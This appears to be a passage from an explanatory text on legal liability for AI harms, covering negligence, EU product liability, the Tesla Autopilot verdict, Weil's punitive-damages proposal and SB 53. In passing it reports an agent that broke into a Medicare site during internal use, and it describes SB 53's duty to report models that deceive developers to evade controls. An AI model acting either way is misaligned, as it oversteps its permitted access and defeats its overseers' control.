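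In "The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance" (1989), David Lewis asked whether it can be just to punish murder more severely than attempted murder when the two offenders were equally wicked. He imagined a system in which everyone convicted of an attempt draws straws, and whoever draws the short straw gets the heavy sentence. Our system works similarly, except that chance events such as the path of a bullet replace the straws. Two people who make the same attempt face the same chance of the heavy sentence, so in one sense they are treated equally. The odds are also roughly appropriate, because an attempt that is more likely to kill is more likely to bring the heavy sentence. Lewis left open whether such a lottery is just.

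His defence of the practice is compatible with the control principle, since it doesn't assume that the murderer deserves more blame. But it is unclear why anyone would choose a lottery over giving every offender the average penalty. If an untested release has a 3% chance of injuring someone and the fine for an injury is $10 million, the state could instead fine every firm that skips the test $300,000. Lotteries make most sense for things that are hard to divide, such as a donated kidney, but a fine is easy to divide. The best reason to wait for an injury is that officials seldom hear about a skipped test until someone gets hurt.

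### Careless conduct that causes harm

Negligence law judges a firm's care by its process, but people can sue only if they have suffered harm. In a 1947 case about a barge that sank in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for deciding whether someone took enough care. It is negligent to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss it would prevent and L is the size of that loss. Suppose the dosing test costs $10,000 and lowers the chance of a $2 million injury from 3% to 1%. It would prevent $40,000 of expected harm, so both firms were negligent to skip it. They couldn't excuse themselves by showing that their competitors skipped it too. In an earlier case about tugboats without radios, Hand held that a whole industry can be careless.

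The injured patient also has to prove that the carelessness caused the injury, usually by showing that this is more likely than not. With these numbers, testing would have prevented two in three injuries, so the patient should win. If testing had lowered the risk only from 3% to 2%, it would have prevented one in three, and the patient would probably lose. Skipping the test would still have been careless, because a $10,000 test would have prevented $20,000 of expected harm.

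### Defective products in the European Union

Under product liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for deaths, injuries, damage to property and loss of personal data caused by defective products. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires, and a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe just by listing many warnings.

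The directive's preamble also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm this causes, so the makers of learning machines don't have the excuse Matthias thought they would. His lift company still wouldn't owe anything for the executive's missed meeting, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money.

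The careful firm could escape liability by proving that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available couldn't have revealed the defect. This is much harder than proving that it took reasonable care. No reasonable test would have caught its assistant's error, but researchers with a large enough budget might have found it. So the firm may have to pay for an accident that wasn't its fault. Like Kiener's duty to explain, this liability isn't a judgment of character.

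Patients also get help proving their case. Courts must presume a defect if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when required, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely, not explain how the model works.

It is less certain that a wrong dose counts as a defect, because the directive excludes mere information. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A firm could argue that its assistant also only gives advice. Courts will have to decide whether to accept that argument, since the assistant is software that produces each answer by running, which makes it look more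 like a faulty medical calculator than a newspaper.

As of early December 2026, the new rules don't apply yet. They cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, and older products stay under the 1985 law. Each country also has to pass its own version. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that from that date German consumers will be able to claim for harm from apps and AI systems. But Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that Austria's government hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. A directive normally gives people no direct claim against a private company, so an injured Austrian might have to wait for the national law.

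The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault led to an AI system's harmful output, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. For now, people who sue over carelessness rely on national law.

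One gap in these laws is harm that happens before a company sells anything. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) identifies this gap as part of the current debate. The new product rules apply only once a product is on the market or in service, so they would probably not cover an agent like the one that broke into the Medicare site while OpenAI was running it internally.

### Honoré on taking the bad luck with the good

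The legal philosopher Tony Honoré defended strict liability, which can make even a careful firm pay for harm it causes, in "Responsibility and Luck" (1988). He compared action to betting. People get credit and rewards when their actions turn out well, even if this was partly luck, so they should also bear the losses when things turn out badly. Honoré thought this system is fair if it applies to everyone and people usually gain more from it than they lose. But he thought legal liability requires a further reason besides causing harm, such as fault or an activity that carries a special risk.

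This seems a good argument for making a firm pay if it keeps the profits from a successful health assistant. The patient took on some of the risk but gets none of those profits, so making the patient pay would be harder to justify. The argument is less convincing for a start-up that makes one product and goes bankrupt after its first accident, because it has no later gains to offset the loss. Someone who accepts the control principle can still agree with Honoré, because he is only explaining who should bear a cost.

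### A jury divides the fault for a Tesla crash

When several people contribute to an accident, a court may have to assign each a percentage of the fault. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

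The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. McGee had already settled with the victims.

The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla shouldn't have let Autopilot run on that road, that it monitored drivers too weakly and that its automatic braking ignored obstacles outside the lane. Tesla (2025) replied, in a motion against the verdict, that McGee had his foot on the accelerator and that no car available at the time could have prevented the crash. This answers the complaint about braking better than the complaint about where Autopilot could run, since without Autopilot, McGee might not have looked for his phone. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the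 evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla's 33% reflects its fault relative to the driver's. The percentages have to add up to 100, so a less reckless driver would probably have left Tesla with a larger share for the same design. Whether Tesla pays at all can also depend on who is hurt. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and Marquette University Law School points out that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing from Tesla.

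Under the new European rules, by contrast, if a court found the car defective, Tesla would owe the two bystanders full compensation despite McGee's carelessness. Tesla could then try to recover some of it from McGee. This protects victims better, but it is an even weaker measure of how much each party was to blame.

The punitive damages are supposed to depend on blame. According to Tesla's motion, Florida law allows them only with clear and convincing evidence of a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the whole judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the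 compensation. The appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

Tesla had sold many other cars with the same features. If the jury was right that the design was reckless, it was reckless in those cars too, but Tesla faced this jury only because one car hit two people.

### Firms too poor to pay

Having to pay for accidents encourages a company to take care only if it has enough money to pay. Suppose a company worth $1 billion releases a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million. A $50 million precaution that removed the risk would prevent twice its cost in expected harm, but the company would save money by skipping it.

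The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Strict liability doesn't solve it, because a bankrupt firm can't pay even if nobody has to prove fault. The problem also undermines Honoré's defence of the system, because the firm's owners keep all the winnings from a good result, but other people bear $9 billion of the losses in a disaster. The EU directive lets countries set up funds to compensate victims of insolvent manufacturers, but these funds won't make the firm any more careful unless riskier firms pay more into them.

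### Weil's proposal to charge for the disaster that didn't happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that reveals a risk of a much larger one. Courts would base the damages on the disaster that could have happened, because after an actual disaster there might be no company left to pay.

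Suppose the firm's system also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident that does $1 million in damage and reveals the danger. Assume for simplicity that the accident and the disaster never both happen. The firm already expects to pay $10 million for the disaster, which leaves $90 million of expected harm that it ignores. To make up the difference, a court would have to award $900 million in punitive damages after the small accident, because 10% of $900 million is $90 million. The firm could just about afford this, and the $50 million precaution would be worth buying.

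This works only if a small accident is likely enough to come before a disaster. If the chance of the small accident were 5%, the award would have to be $1.8 billion, which is more than the firm is worth. A hidden flaw that does nothing until it causes a catastrophe would never lead to an award.

Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that never happened. If the chance of disaster was 0.5%, the right award in the example would be $450 million, and at 2% it would be $1.8 billion. Experts could easily disagree by more than a factor of four about an unfamiliar AI system. Jurors who have just heard about one accident may overestimate the chance of a worse one, as people did after reading about the drowned child.

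American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in 2007 that juries can't use them to punish a company for harming people who aren't part of the case. The award in the example is 900 times the compensation. The Court did uphold an award 526 times the actual damages in 1993, partly because the company's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But the possible victim in that case was the one suing, whereas most victims of an AI disaster would not be part of the lawsuit.

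Weil would also allow these awards without proof of malice or recklessness. A careful firm could then owe $900 million after an accident that wasn't its fault. That might be a reasonable price for exposing others to danger, but it would be a mistake to call it a punishment. It also can't encourage precautions against a risk nobody could have discovered.

The proposal works like the lottery Lewis described. Two firms take the same risk, and the one with the small accident pays $900 million while the other pays nothing. Weil would reduce this difference by requiring companies to carry insurance. An insurer that inspected both firms would charge them about the same premium, and would charge less to a firm that ran the missing test. This is probably the best part of the proposal, because premiums would depend on the risk a firm takes instead of its luck. But insurers would have to be willing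 to cover large AI losses, and some are trying to limit their exposure. Companies would also have to admit to their small accidents, which they would have a strong reason to hide.

### Duties that apply before anyone gets hurt

Legislators can avoid many of these problems by requiring precautions directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose models) to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Most kinds of incident involve death or injury, but a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. This lets officials learn about some near misses.

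The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, small compared with $100 million of expected harm. Developers also write their own plans, so a developer that promises little has less to breach. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

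In the EU, the AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must decide who oversees each risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who checks that the process works. They must also give these people enough money, staff and information. Assigning responsibility in advance is a sensible response to the problem of many hands. In the earlier example of the mixed-up units, each team assumed that the other had checked, which is less likely when somebody is already responsible.

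The US Congress has passed no comparable law. In December 2026, the news site Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

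Laws of this kind can treat a lucky and an unlucky firm alike, but most wouldn't apply to the two firms with health assistants. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers companies that train frontier models, not small firms that build products on them. The much older rules on medical devices are the most likely to apply to both firms. In many countries, they require evidence of safety before a company can sell software that tells patients what dose to take.
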